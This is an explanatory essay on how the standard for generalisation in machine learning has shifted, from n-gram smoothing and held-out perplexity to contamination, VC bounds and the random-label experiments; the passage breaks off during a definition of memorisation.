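# How the standard for generalisation in machine learning has changed

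## The claim that standards have risen, and the terms it uses

In machine learning, generalisation is success on cases outside a model's training data. A translation program that could only return translations from its training data would be of little use, since people build such programs to translate sentences that nobody has translated yet. Researchers therefore treat generalisation as the main sign that a model has learned something. They agree much less on how far outside the training data a case must lie before success on it counts. The usual standard for language models, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece and now also solve mathematical problems, seems to have become much stricter over the past few decades.

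Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, made this claim on 13 December 2024 at NeurIPS, a yearly machine learning conference. *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (Dastin, 2024) put the audience in the thousands. Sutskever was there to accept an award for *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, which he wrote with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. It was one of two winners of the Test of Time award, which goes to papers from ten years earlier that have shaped the field (Belgrave, Fan and colleagues, 2024, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards*). After the talk, someone from the University of Toronto asked him whether large language models generalise multi-hop reasoning out of distribution. Multi-hop reasoning chains several steps together, such as finding out who wrote a book and then where that person was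 born. "Out of distribution" means, roughly, on cases of a different kind from those in the training data.

Sutskever declined to answer yes or no. According to *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲* (2024), a word-for-word transcript on the Chinese programmers' site CSDN, he first asked what the questioner's terms meant. He then recalled the translation systems that came before deep learning, which used n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) and phrase tables. Generalisation then meant not having "the same phrasing as in the data set", he said. Now, when a model scores highly in a mathematics competition, people may object that it only memorised ideas discussed on some internet forum. He accepted that this might be so ("maybe it's in distribution maybe it's memorization"), but he thought that "our standards for what counts as generalization have increased", and by a great deal. He said that models do generalise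 out of distribution to some degree, though probably not as well as human beings. In 2025, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said they generalise "dramatically worse than people".

This was an unprepared answer from a man who had helped build the models in question, and he gave no evidence for his account of the history. He also compared translation in the past with competition mathematics in the present. Some of the extra strictness may come from the task, because people set competition problems to find out who can think of a solution, which is not why they have sentences translated. Still, the claim is specific enough to check once its terms are defined.

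### Training data, test data and distributions

A model's training data are the examples its developers use to set its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. For a present-day language model, they include a large part of the text on the public web and, in later stages of training, smaller collections of questions with worked answers. A held-out test set consists of examples the developers keep out of training and use only to measure performance. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which the whole field depends. Model builders may use the training set however they like, but their models are ranked by performance on the test set.

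*Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses two imaginary students to show why a test needs new questions. Ellie has memorised the answers to every exam question from previous years. Irene has a poor memory but picks up patterns, and gets 90% of questions right. If the exam reuses old questions, Ellie scores 100%. If the questions are new, Irene may still get 90%, while Ellie has no memorised answers to use. Reusing old questions therefore ranks the students in the wrong order for predicting how they will do next year.

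Ellie's success is memorisation, meaning that it depends on having stored particular training examples. A score shows only that an answer was right, not how it was produced, so ruling out memorisation requires knowing something about the training data as well.

With web-scale training data, it is hard to know whether a test set is contaminated, meaning that the training data contains test items or equivalents of them. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of duplicate. Exact duplicates repeat a test item verbatim apart from formatting. Semantic duplicates are worded differently but share the logical core, so learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. A test set can therefore be held out, in that nobody deliberately trained on it, while the training data contains the same problems in different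 words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues write that "True hold-out has never been tried", where true hold-out means a strict separation that someone has verified on open training data. This is hard to dispute for large language models, but it does not hold for small models whose training data an experimenter has built from scratch.

A distribution is the source from which examples come, described by probabilities. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of 449 papers on language processing, write the probability of meeting an input *x* together with an output *y* as a product:

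*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*)

The factor *p*(*x*) describes how often each input occurs, and *p*(*y* | *x*) describes how likely each output is for a given input. When both factors are the same in training and testing, the test is in-distribution, or i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed"). When either differs, the test is out-of-distribution. Researchers most often study covariate shift, in which only *p*(*x*) changes. For example, a model might be trained on multiplication with numbers up to 20 and tested on numbers in the hundreds, where the rules of multiplication are the same. In label shift, the same input calls for a different output. For example, "it doesn't run" is negative in a software review but positive in a mascara review. In full shift, both factors change.

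"Out-of-distribution" means little unless the writer specifies how the test data differ from the training data. Often nobody has checked whether they differ at all. Hupkes and colleagues used a separate category, "assumed shift", for studies that assumed a difference without checking, in some cases because the training data were not public.

Whether text is out-of-distribution depends on what the model was trained on. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found it difficult to define truly out-of-distribution text for a model with massive pretraining, so it trained a model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of GPT-4-generated stories that should contain essentially no spelling mistakes. It then put a single typo into each of a chosen percentage of words. A misspelt word is entirely out-of-distribution for that model, but not for an ordinary chatbot. The blogger shash42, in *Does "generalization"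 generalize?*, mentions misspelt queries as something that language models now handle routinely.

### Four standards for "outside the training data"

Suppose a model is trained on a few thousand school multiplication problems, including this one: "A chess club has 12 tables with 8 players at each. How many players are there?" The answer is 96. The table lists five problems an examiner could set next.

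| Test problem | Relation to the training data | Standard it illustrates |
|---|---|---|
| The chess club problem, word for word | Copy | None |
| "Eight people sit at each of a chess club's 12 tables. How many are playing?" | Same problem in other words | New-wording |
| "A baker fills 15 trays with 6 rolls each. How many rolls are there?" | Fresh draw from the same source | New-sample |
| "The 96 players hold a knockout tournament without draws, and the loser of each game goes home. How many games does it take to find the winner?" | No training problem has a solution that carries over | New-problem |
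| A question about whole numbers that no mathematician has been able to answer | No known solution anywhere | New-to-everyone |

The new-wording standard requires only that the test item, or the model's output, does not repeat the wording of the training text. Sutskever attributed this standard to the years before deep learning. A model can meet it on the chess club problem by recognising that two sentences mean the same thing and returning the stored answer, 96.

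Under the new-sample standard, test items are fresh draws from the same source as the training data. Textbooks use "generalisation" in this sense. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* states the goal as accurate prediction on new examples from the same underlying population. The standard governs how test items are picked and does not guarantee that any single item is new. If the source produces only a few kinds of problem with small numbers, a fresh draw will occasionally repeat one from the training data. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025), a position paper, criticises in-distribution testing for this reason and proposes that no test example may be too similar to any training example.

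The new-sample standard also doesn't account for how many similar problems the model has seen. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares two hypothetical models, one that has seen 3 word problems in the style of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and one that has seen 10,000. The first may still need several steps of adaptive reasoning to solve its next problem, while the second can rely on something like muscle memory, even though both problems may be equally new samples.

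The new-problem standard requires a solution that no close match in the training data supplies. Multiplying doesn't solve the tournament problem. One way to solve it is to notice that each game eliminates exactly one player and 95 players must be eliminated, so it takes 95 games. But this is a stock puzzle, and the training data of a model trained on the public web very probably includes it with that explanation. For such a model, the question tests at most whether it can handle new wording. Whether a problem is new in this sense depends on the training data and can't be judged from the problem alone.

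The new-to-everyone standard requires that the problem had no known solution when the model solved it. No school exercise meets it, although the tournament puzzle did until someone first found the trick. The advantage of this standard is that nobody has to check whether the model copied the answer, since there was no known solution to copy. The training data may still have contained facts and techniques used in the solution.

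Spiesberger and colleagues draw a different line. They call generalisation shallow when training on duplicates of some items in a benchmark (a public test set for comparing models) raises scores on the benchmark's other items but not on related benchmarks. For example, a model might get better at every problem about tables, trays and crates but no better at other arithmetic. shash42 would drop the lines and treat generalisation as a continuous spectrum of how far one can correctly extrapolate from what one has seen. This is probably right as a description of models, but there is no agreed unit for the distance between a problem and several trillion words of training text. With a named standard, a reader at least knows what a given test required.

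### Three readings of the change

Sutskever's claim, that people now ask for more before they use the word, is compatible with at least three accounts of why.

On the rising-bar reading, people raised the requirement because models kept meeting the old one. Benchmark scores fit this reading. GLUE, a suite of language understanding tests, came out in 2018 with the best scores between 60 and 70, and in less than a year scores had passed 90. Hupkes and colleagues report that as models made this kind of progress, researchers realised that a very high score on an in-distribution test does not make a model robust in the way people are. They cite many studies in which models with excellent scores on random splits failed on slightly different kinds of input. If this reading is right, critics now withhold the word "generalisation" from results that would easily have earned it in 2005, and the standard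 became stricter because models really did improve.

On the growing-data reading, people still want to know what they always did, whether the model worked out the answer or already had it, but the growth of training data means it takes a harder test to find out. When a system learned from a modest collection of translated sentences, a sentence whose wording was absent from the collection was usually absent in every other form too, so checking the wording was a fair check on memorisation. Spiesberger and colleagues cite an estimate that training corpora have grown by a factor of thousands since 2020, and point out that more test items will end up in them unless filtering keeps pace. Sutskever's example fits this reading better than his conclusion does, because the complaint about the forum only makes sense if the forum is in the training data. The weakness of this reading is that several of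 the failures Hupkes and colleagues cite come from studies from 2018 and 2019, before the growth that Spiesberger and colleagues describe, and some of those studies used small artificial datasets whose contents the experimenters knew completely.

Strict and lenient standards may also have existed side by side all along, in different communities (the parallel-standards reading). Psychologists who study language have tested people on invented words since Jean Berko's "wug" experiments of 1958, in which children had to give the plural of a word they had never heard. Hupkes and colleagues trace the demand that a learner recombine known parts into unfamiliar wholes to work by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn in 1988, long before language models performed well. Engineers, meanwhile, split their data at random into training and test sets and reported the test score. The apparent rise may therefore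 be partly a change of audience, as psychologists, mathematicians and the general public began to judge systems that only engineers had judged before. But the standard did change within language processing at least, where, according to Hupkes and colleagues, researchers for decades commonly required only that training and test data be different.

More than one of these accounts may be true, but they lead to different conclusions about Sutskever's competition score. If the standard has risen, the score is an achievement and the critic has changed what counts as generalisation. If the growth of the training data explains the change, nobody can judge the score until someone has searched that data for the forum thread. If the critic and the admirer have used different standards from the start, they could agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about whether it generalises.

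## Language models built from word counts

The translation systems that Sutskever recalled belong to a well-documented period. From the 1970s until neural networks replaced them in the 2010s, most language models were tables of word counts, used in speech recognition, spelling correction and translation. A speech recogniser can't tell "it takes two" from "it takes too" by the sound, so it needs a model of which one people are more likely to say. Sutskever is right that the builders of these models spent much of their effort on wording that was missing from the training text. It is less clear that they defined generalisation in terms of such wording, because their tests did not check for it.

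### Estimating the next word

A language model gives every possible sentence a probability, usually by going through the sentence word by word and multiplying the probabilities of each word given the words before it. An n-gram model looks back only *n* − 1 words. In the simplest useful case, the bigram model, *n* is 2 and each word depends only on the one before it:

*p*(sentence) ≈ *p*(*w*₁ | start) · *p*(*w*₂ | *w*₁) · … · *p*(end | last word)

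Here "start" and "end" are markers for the edges of the sentence. Each factor is a ratio of two counts, where *c* stands for the number of occurrences in the training text:

*p*(*w*₂ | *w*₁) = *c*(*w*₁ *w*₂) / *c*(*w*₁)

Chen and Goodman (1998), in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, work through an example with a training text of three sentences:

- She read a book by Cher
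- John read Moby Dick
- Mary read a different book

"John read a book" is not among the training sentences. One training sentence in three starts with "John", and "read" always follows "John". "A" follows "read" in two cases out of three, "book" follows "a" in one case out of two, and one of the two occurrences of "book" ends its sentence. The model therefore gives the new sentence a probability of 1/3 × 1 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/18, or about 0.06. Even a model this small can give a new sentence a probability above zero, as long as every pair of neighbouring words in it has occurred in the training sentences.

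"Cher read a book" is just as ordinary, but no training sentence starts with "Cher", and "read" never follows "Cher". Two of the five factors are therefore zero, so the product is zero. A speech recogniser that used this model could never output the sentence, no matter how clearly someone pronounced it.

Collecting more text improves these models only slowly. Peter Norvig's essay *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* points out that a model that predicts each word from the previous two must estimate 10¹⁵ probabilities if its vocabulary is 100,000 words, one for each three-word combination. A trillion words of text can contain at most a thousandth of those combinations. Most of the missing ones are nonsense, but many are good English, and the counts alone don't show which.

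### Giving unseen pairs a probability

Smoothing is the general name for methods that take some probability away from word sequences in the training text and give it to others. The simplest method, add-one smoothing, pretends that every possible pair occurred once more than it did. The three sentences contain 11 different words, so each numerator goes up by 1 and each denominator by 11. "Read" after "Cher" then has a probability of (0 + 1)/(1 + 11), or 1/12, instead of zero. "Cher read a book" as a whole comes out at about 0.00003, and "John read a book" falls from 0.06 to about 0.0001. Chen and Goodman consider both figures more reasonable than the old ones, since few people say "John read a book" once in every eighteen sentences. (Strictly, the end marker should count as a twelfth word, which would lower both figures a little.)

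Add-one smoothing treats all unseen pairs alike, so "Cher Moby" also gets 1/12. Chen and Goodman use the example of "burnish the" and "burnish thou" in the 1996 version of *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*. If neither pair is in the training text, add-one smoothing makes them equally probable, although "the" is a far more common word than "thou". This family of methods performed poorly in their experiments.

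Interpolation fixes this by mixing the pair counts with the frequency of the single word:

*p*(*w*₂ | *w*₁) = λ · *c*(*w*₁ *w*₂)/*c*(*w*₁) + (1 − λ) · *c*(*w*₂)/*N*

*N* is the total number of words, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the model gives to word pairs. The three training sentences have 18 words, counting the end markers. "Read" occurs three times and "Moby" once. With λ at one half, the probability of "read" after "Cher" is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 3/18 = 1/12, while that of "Moby" after "Cher" is 1/36. The table gives the results for whole sentences.

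| Sentence | Counts only | Add-one | Interpolation, λ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| John read a book | 0.06 | 0.0001 | 0.0045 |
| Cher read a book | 0 | 0.00003 | 0.00009 |

Back-off, which Slava Katz introduced in 1987, uses the pair count whenever the pair has occurred and turns to single-word frequencies only when it hasn't. It first reduces the smaller pair counts slightly to leave some probability for unseen pairs. Single-word frequencies can mislead, however. In a text where "Francisco" is common but only ever follows "San", back-off makes "Francisco" too likely after words it has never followed. Chen and Goodman, in the 1999 journal version of the study, use this example to explain Kneser–Ney smoothing, which uses the number of different words a word has followed instead of how often it has occurred. Their own variant beat every other method they tested.

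Choosing λ raises a problem that is not specific to language. If an engineer picks the λ that works best on the text that supplied the counts, the result is always λ = 1, because no other value fits that text better. The model then relies entirely on pairs it has already seen, and fails on the first new one. The 1996 version therefore requires λ to be set using separate text, and describes a method that Frederick Jelinek and Robert Mercer published in 1980, in which different parts of the training text take turns in this role. Engineers thus had to distinguish between fitting old text and predicting new text while building an n-gram model, before anyone evaluated the finished product.

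### Perplexity on held-out text

For the evaluation itself, researchers measured how much probability a model gave to text it had not been trained on. The standard measure is perplexity. If *T* is a test text of *W* words and *p*(*T*) is the probability the model gives it,

perplexity = *p*(*T*)^(−1/*W*)

A model that gave 200 words equal probability at every step would have a perplexity of 200. A lower perplexity is better. If the test text is just "Cher read a book", with the end marker counted as a fifth word, add-one smoothing gives a perplexity of about 8 and interpolation about 6.4. Without smoothing, the perplexity is infinite because the model gives the sentence zero probability. Chen and Goodman report that n-gram models typically had perplexities between 50 and almost 1,000 on real English, depending on the kind of text.

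This practice doesn't fit Sutskever's summary that generalisation meant not having the same phrasing as in the data set. Perplexity counts every word of the test text equally, whether or not the phrase it belongs to also appears in the training text. It measures success on fresh text, which is the new-sample standard. Researchers used it long before deep learning. Katz, for example, compared his method with two others on a test set of 100 sentences, and the trigram models (*n* = 3) had perplexities of 88, 89 and 91. A decade later, Chen and Goodman criticised this comparison for using only one training text of one size and one small test set. They did not ask whether the 100 sentences resembled the training text too closely. Their own tests used held-out segments of about 50,000 words, one for the final score and two for tuning.

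New wording still mattered a great deal because it was the main source of bad scores. An n-gram model does well on common phrases almost automatically, so the differences between smoothing methods come largely from word sequences that are rare or absent in training. Someone who worked on these models could easily remember handling new wording as the definition of generalisation, when it was only the main difficulty. Searching the training data for runs of words from the test set would make new wording an actual requirement, and this kind of search is now familiar as a check for contamination.

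### Translation with phrase tables

Translation, Sutskever's own example, is where n-gram models became really large. The statistical systems combined two models. To translate a German sentence *x*, a system looked for the English sentence *y* with the highest value of

*p*(*y*) · *p*(*x* | *y*)

The first factor comes from a language model of English and favours fluent sentences. The second comes from a translation model and favours sentences that match the German. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023), which compares that period with the present one, explains why the two models grew at different speeds. A translation model needs translated text, which is scarce for most languages, but the language model can learn from any English text.

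In phrase-based systems, the translation model was a phrase table, a very long list of short word sequences with their possible translations and a probability for each. Programs compiled these lists from translated documents. Suppose the table pairs "das rote Haus" with "the red house", and "wurde gestern verkauft" with both "was sold yesterday" and "was yesterday sold". To translate "Das rote Haus wurde gestern verkauft", the system joins the stored pieces and uses the language model to choose "was sold yesterday", because "sold yesterday" is much more common in English than "yesterday sold". Neither the German sentence nor its translation has to occur in the training data, but all of the pieces do.

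Researchers compared such systems by having them translate held-out sentences that people had also translated. The usual score, BLEU, depends on how many of the short word sequences in the system's output also occur in the human version. As with perplexity, nobody deducted points for repeating the training data. A system that found the entire test sentence in its training data, with a good translation next to it, would have received full credit. The doubts that Saphra and colleagues record from those years were instead that BLEU did not always agree with human judges and that a score based on phrases might favour systems based on phrases.

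In 2005, Franz Och of Google showed a workshop audience that BLEU rose by a similar amount each time the language model's training text doubled, up to well over a trillion words. *First Tragedy, then Parse*, by Saphra and colleagues, includes the recollection of a co-author who was in the room and remembers visible shock among researchers whose work had just become irrelevant. Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google published the method in 2007, with an n-gram model built from 2 trillion tokens (words and punctuation marks). Saphra and colleagues call this a large language model in an important sense, since neural models of the early 2020s were trained on similar amounts of text. They also note that Google's statistical system remained a "phrase-based lookup table" until it was retired.

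The figure of 2 trillion complicates the growing-data reading of Sutskever's claim, on which standards became stricter mainly because so much more text now goes into training. Some models already learned from text on that scale in 2007. But a table of short word sequences could not have made use of a forum discussion of a competition problem, even if the discussion had been in its training text many times over. It could only have reproduced fragments of the wording. For the suspicion about the forum to make sense, models also had to become able to use text that is related to a question in content but not in wording. The amount of training data can therefore be only part of the explanation. (For translated text, which was much scarcer, the growing-data reading may still be right.)

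### "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously"

Linguists had been asking for more than good scores on fresh text since before most of this work began. In 1957, Noam Chomsky compared two sentences:

- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

"Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" are both meaningless, but any English speaker can tell that only the first is grammatical. Chomsky argued that it was fair to assume that neither sentence, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English, so a statistical model would rule out both "on identical grounds". Since speakers do distinguish them, he concluded that their knowledge of grammar could not consist of statistics about which words have occurred together.

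If "statistical model" means a table of raw counts, Chomsky's argument is correct, because such a model gives both sentences a probability of zero, just as it does "Cher read a book". Pereira (2000) replied in *Formal grammar and information theory* that Chomsky had tacitly assumed every probabilistic model gives unseen events a probability of zero. That assumption was already out of date in 1957, since I. J. Good had published a smoothing method in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's.

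Smoothing alone is not much of an answer, though. Add-one smoothing would give Chomsky's sentences non-zero probabilities without any regard to grammar, and so would interpolation with single-word frequencies, because the two sentences contain the same words. Pereira needed a model in which an unseen pair could be probable or improbable depending on what kinds of words it consists of. He used a bigram model with hidden classes:

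*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *c*) · *p*(*c* | *x*), summed over the classes *c*

To predict the next word, the model combines the probability of each class *c* given the current word *x* with the probability of each next word *y* given the class. No one specifies the classes in advance. Training adjusts both sets of probabilities to fit the text. For example, if "green" often comes before nouns, training may link it mainly to a class that makes nouns likely. "Ideas" can then be a likely next word even if "green ideas" never occurs in the text. Pereira trained a model with 16 classes on newspaper text and found that it made the grammatical sentence about 200,000 times as probable as the ungrammatical one.

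Memorisation is unlikely to explain such a large ratio, although Chomsky's sentence had been famous for decades by 2000 and the training data could have included a newspaper article that quoted it. A model with 16 classes has very little room to store particular word pairs. For a vocabulary of 20,000 words, a full table of pairs has 400 million entries, while the class model has about 640,000 numbers to estimate, so it has to treat many words as roughly interchangeable. Pereira concludes, reasonably, that even a very simple statistical model can meet "Chomsky's particular challenge".

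The result counters the claim that statistical models must fail on such sentences, but it doesn't show that this model could tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in general. A model that uses only the previous word could not do so reliably, because an English verb may have to agree with a subject many words earlier. In *Colorless Green Ideas Sleep Furiously Revisited*, Reali, Dale and Christiansen (2005) tested the same question in people by teaching volunteers sequences from an artificial grammar. The volunteers could recognise new grammatical sequences made up of pairs that had never occurred in training, so they were not looking up pair counts. Linguists still disagree about whether probability is the right foundation for a theory of grammar. For example, *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, by Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues, is a reply to a 2017 proposal to base grammar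 on probability.

Chomsky never accepted prediction as the test. At a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2011, in remarks quoted in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, he complained of a notion of success that he considered new to science, one that "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". A lower perplexity would not have impressed him, even on new text. This is good evidence for the parallel-standards reading of Sutskever's claim. In 1957, Chomsky already wanted correct judgements on sentences with no familiar parts, while thirty years later engineers were content with a slightly better average on 100 new sentences, which was a sensible measure for choosing between speech recognisers.

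### Word vectors

Pereira's classes let a model treat different words as similar, but only in a small number of ways. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) took the idea much further. It described n-gram models as handling a new sentence by "gluing" together short, overlapping pieces of training text, and criticised them for ignoring everything except the last word or two and for ignoring similarity between words. After training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom", a model ought to find "A dog was running in a room" more probable. A table of word-pair counts can't make this connection, because the two sentences have no pair of neighbouring words in common and their only shared word is "in".

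Their model gives each word in the vocabulary a vector, a list of 30 to 100 numbers. A neural network takes the vectors of the preceding words, four in most of the experiments, and calculates the probability of each word in the vocabulary coming next. After each prediction during training, the algorithm adjusts the network and the vectors to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. Because "cat" and "dog" occur in similar contexts, these adjustments tend to give them similar vectors, without anyone having to specify that cats and dogs are alike.

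The network's output also changes smoothly with its input, so similar vectors lead to similar predictions. When training makes "The cat is walking in the bedroom" more probable, it also raises the probability of the sentence with "dog" for "cat", "running" for "walking", "room" for "bedroom", or any combination of these. If six of the seven words have one close substitute each, there are 64 such sentences, including the original, and the model learns something about all of them from one.

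Bengio and colleagues tested the model on the Brown corpus, a collection of about 1.2 million words from many kinds of English text, and on about 16 million words of Associated Press news. The table shows perplexities on the held-out test portions.

| Model | Brown | AP News |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network mixed with a trigram model | 252 | 109 |
| The same network alone | 276 | not reported |
| Best n-gram model | 312 | 117 |
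| Interpolated trigram model | 336 | 132 |

The best n-gram model on Brown grouped words into 500 classes, so the network beat a model that already made some use of similarity between words. The network also made better use of context. When the researchers increased the context from two words to four, the perplexity of one version fell from 293 to 279, while that of a comparable n-gram model only fell from 323 to 321. But the best figures in both columns are for mixtures, which in the Brown tests gave equal weight to the network and the trigram model. Mixing helped every time, so the stored word sequences evidently still contained information that the network had not captured. Bengio and colleagues took the improvement as a sign that the two models make their errors in different places.

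The advantage was much smaller on AP News, where the n-gram model's perplexity was about 8% higher than the mixture's, compared with 24% on Brown. One possible reason is that the news training text was over seventeen times as long, so the test contained fewer unseen word sequences and similarity mattered less. Another is that the network had not finished learning. Five passes through the news text took three weeks on 40 processors, and the researchers saw no sign that further training would have hurt. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

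Before training, the researchers replaced all words that occurred three times or fewer in Brown with a single symbol, and they did the same with rare words and proper nouns in the news text. The test text therefore contained only new combinations of familiar words. Even so, the network alone had a perplexity of 175 on its Brown training text and 276 on the test text. Statistical learning theory studies such gaps between training and test performance.

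Word vectors made new wording weaker evidence that a sentence was unfamiliar to a model. When none of a sentence's word sequences appear in the training text, a model built from a table of word sequences can use little more than single-word frequencies to estimate the sentence's probability. Bengio and colleagues' model, after learning from "The cat is walking in the bedroom", can give a high probability to "A dog was running in a room" because the two sentences are so similar, even if no two neighbouring words of the second appear together in the training text.

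## Theory and tests of error on new samples

Statistical learning theory compares two averages. A model's empirical risk is its average loss on a particular set of examples, usually the training set. Its true risk is the average loss it would have over everything the source can produce. For a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer a loss of 0, so both risks are error rates:

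- empirical risk = wrong answers on *n* examples ÷ *n*
- true risk = probability of a wrong answer on a fresh draw from the source
- generalisation gap = true risk − empirical risk

Ellie, the imaginary student who memorised old exams, has an empirical risk of zero on those exams and a much higher true risk. A good model needs both a low empirical risk and a small gap between the two risks. A small gap alone is not enough, since a student who guesses every answer does equally badly on old and new questions.

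### What a held-out test guarantees

Nobody can observe the true risk directly, but a held-out test set gives an estimate. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 20% of everything its source produces. Each test item is then like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" one time in five, and over many tosses the share of wrong answers will be close to 20%. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits how often the share on *n* items can be off by more than a margin ε:

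probability of being off by more than ε ≤ 2 · *e*^(−2*n*ε²)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be 0.05, so 2*n*ε² must equal the natural logarithm of 40, or about 3.69. With 10,000 test items, ε is √(3.69/20,000), or about 0.0136. The measured error rate is therefore within about 1.4 percentage points of the true risk in at least 95% of possible draws.

*Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) uses the same inequality to calculate how large a test set must be. A margin of ten points at 95% confidence requires 185 examples, while a margin of one point at 99% requires 26,492. Halving the margin quadruples the number of examples needed. *Dive into Deep Learning* remarks that thousands of papers a year nevertheless treat improvements of one point or less as important. Some of these improvements are real, because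 two models tested on the same items can be compared more precisely than their separate margins suggest.

The calculation requires test items that are drawn independently from the same source as the cases the user cares about, and that nobody used to choose the model. It doesn't depend on how many parameters the model has, how the model works, or whether the test items resemble the training data. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, point out that independence depends on how one samples from a collection and not on what is in it, so one can draw independent samples from a collection of near-identical items. Hoeffding's inequality therefore gives a guarantee for the new-sample standard but not for any stricter one.

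### From one model to every model that training could choose

A test set measures how well a model does on new samples but doesn't explain why fitting the training data should have helped. To explain this, theorists wanted a guarantee based on the training error. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) sets out why applying Hoeffding's inequality to the training set doesn't work. For any model fixed in advance, only a small share of possible datasets are misleading. But training chooses the model after the dataset is known, and it may choose a model for which that dataset is misleading.

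The classical solution is to ask for a guarantee that covers every model training could have chosen. If there are *M* of them, the probability that the data are misleading for at least one is at most *M* times the probability for a single model. Solving for the margin as before gives

gap ≤ √((ln *M* + ln(2/δ)) / (2*n*))

where δ is the accepted probability of failure, such as 0.05. With 10,000 training examples and a million possible models, the margin is 3.0 points, compared with 1.4 for a single model. The number of models matters little because only its logarithm enters the formula. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, accordingly defines a generalisation bound as a limit on the largest gap for any model in the set.

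Many sets of models are infinite, however, such as the set of straight lines that could divide a sheet of paper into two categories. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis solved this problem around 1970 by counting the different ways in which the models can label a given set of points. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the models can label in every possible way. For straight lines it is 3, because lines can label three points that form a triangle in all eight ways but cannot label any four points in all sixteen. If the VC dimension is *d*, the gap is at most about √(*d*/*n*), apart from a constant and a logarithmic factor.

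The bound relies on the fact that a limited set of models cannot fit every possible set of labels. If a straight line correctly divides a thousand points, this is good evidence that it will divide the next thousand too, because no straight line could fit most arbitrary labellings of that many points. The bound still assumes that all samples are drawn independently from one source. The textbook gives the example of predicting coffee quality from a dataset that contains no cheap coffee, which leaves "no chance" of learning how good cheap coffees are, however small the VC dimension.

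### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether neural networks for image recognition are limited in this way in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, and gave every training picture a random category. One frog might be labelled a truck and the next a ship, so there was no relation between pictures and labels to learn. They trained standard networks on these labels with the same settings as for the real ones. The table gives the accuracies without regularisation (techniques for keeping models simple).

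| Network | Parameters | Real labels: training | Real labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

The networks learned the randomly labelled training set almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on the test set. Training took only slightly longer than with real labels. The networks also fitted images of random pixels. ImageNet is a much larger collection, with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A bigger Inception network learned 95.20% of the random labels on it, although nobody had adjusted the network's settings for the task.

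These results rule out VC bounds as an explanation, because such a bound depends on the network and the number of examples but not on the labels. The small Inception network has a gap of 90 points on random labels. A bound that covers this case must be at least 90 points, and the same bound applies to real labels, where the gap is only 14. The bound is true but vacuous, meaning that it permits an error rate no better than guessing. In the typical case, according to *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025), the permitted rate is above 100%. Counting models also gives a vacuous bound. If each of the network's parameters takes 32 bits, the formula with ln *M* limits the gap to about 1,900 percentage points.

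Zhang and colleagues found that regularisation helped networks generalise but was not decisive. This weakens a possible defence of the classical view, that regularisation in effect restricts the network to a small, simple set of models. Turning off both regularisation techniques used on CIFAR-10 lowered the small Inception network's test accuracy from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet, a network still learned 91.18% of the random labels with two regularisation techniques turned on. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) re-examines the puzzle and concludes that the learning algorithm "does not have a simple model class, yet generalizes well".

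Some parameter settings that fit the training pictures also label new pictures correctly, while others that fit just as well label them wrongly. Researchers need to explain why training finds the good settings. One possible explanation is that gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, favours solutions with small parameters. Zhang and colleagues showed this for linear models, but the size of the parameters didn't predict the error on new pictures. On a set of handwritten digits, changing how the images were prepared raised the measure of parameter size from 220 to 390 but lowered the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%.

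The experiment does not undermine held-out testing. Whatever the network's capacity, Hoeffding's inequality still limits how far the 85.75% figure is likely to be from the true value. The experiment shows that the network could memorise real labels, but not that it does so when trained on them.

### Why rare cases can require memorisation

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a definition that makes it possible to say how much a network does memorise. Train the model many times with a particular example in the training set, and many times without it. The memorisation value of that example is

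probability of the right label when trained with it − probability of the right label when trained without it

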